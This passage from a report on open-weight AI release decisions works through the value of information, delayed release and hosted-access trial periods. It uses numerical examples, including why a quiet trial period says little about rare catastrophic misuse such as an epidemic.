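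The expected harm is $29 billion, so publishing immediately gains $1 billion on average. If the developer could find out beforehand which case is true, it would publish only in the first case. That case has a 90% chance and gains $20 billion, so the average gain would be $18 billion. Perfect information before release is therefore worth the difference, $17 billion. After release, the same information could not reverse the decision, but it could still help defenders and inform the next release.

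Waiting reduces the gain, but in this example a delay that cut it by a tenth would still leave $16.2 billion. The case for waiting is much weaker if another developer is about to publish a similar model, since most of the harm would then occur anyway. It is also weaker if the research would take longer than the model stays useful.

Research is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. The attempt rate contributes most of the uncertainty, but Righetti expects it to be among the hardest inputs to improve. Government agencies with private information may have more options, and a developer would need help from governments to study it. Laboratory success is easier to study, and a developer can fund a trial of it itself. For science graduates, Righetti's interval for laboratory success spans a factor of 40, and knowing the exact value would cut the range for attempts by capable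 graduates from about 580-fold to 180-fold.

A period of hosted access also provides information, because the developer has logs that it would lose after releasing the weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to offer controlled access first and to publish weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient time. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* defends open models but accepts that the most advanced ones may pose unfamiliar risks, some of which may be discovered only after release.

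A trial period with no rise in attacks is good evidence that a release hasn't increased common crimes such as fraud, which would show up within months, but it is poor evidence about the rarest attacks. If a release raised the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%, the chance of seeing none in the next ten years would still be 90%, compared with 98.5% without the release. A developer that released first and watched for epidemics would therefore probably not discover its mistake within a decade.
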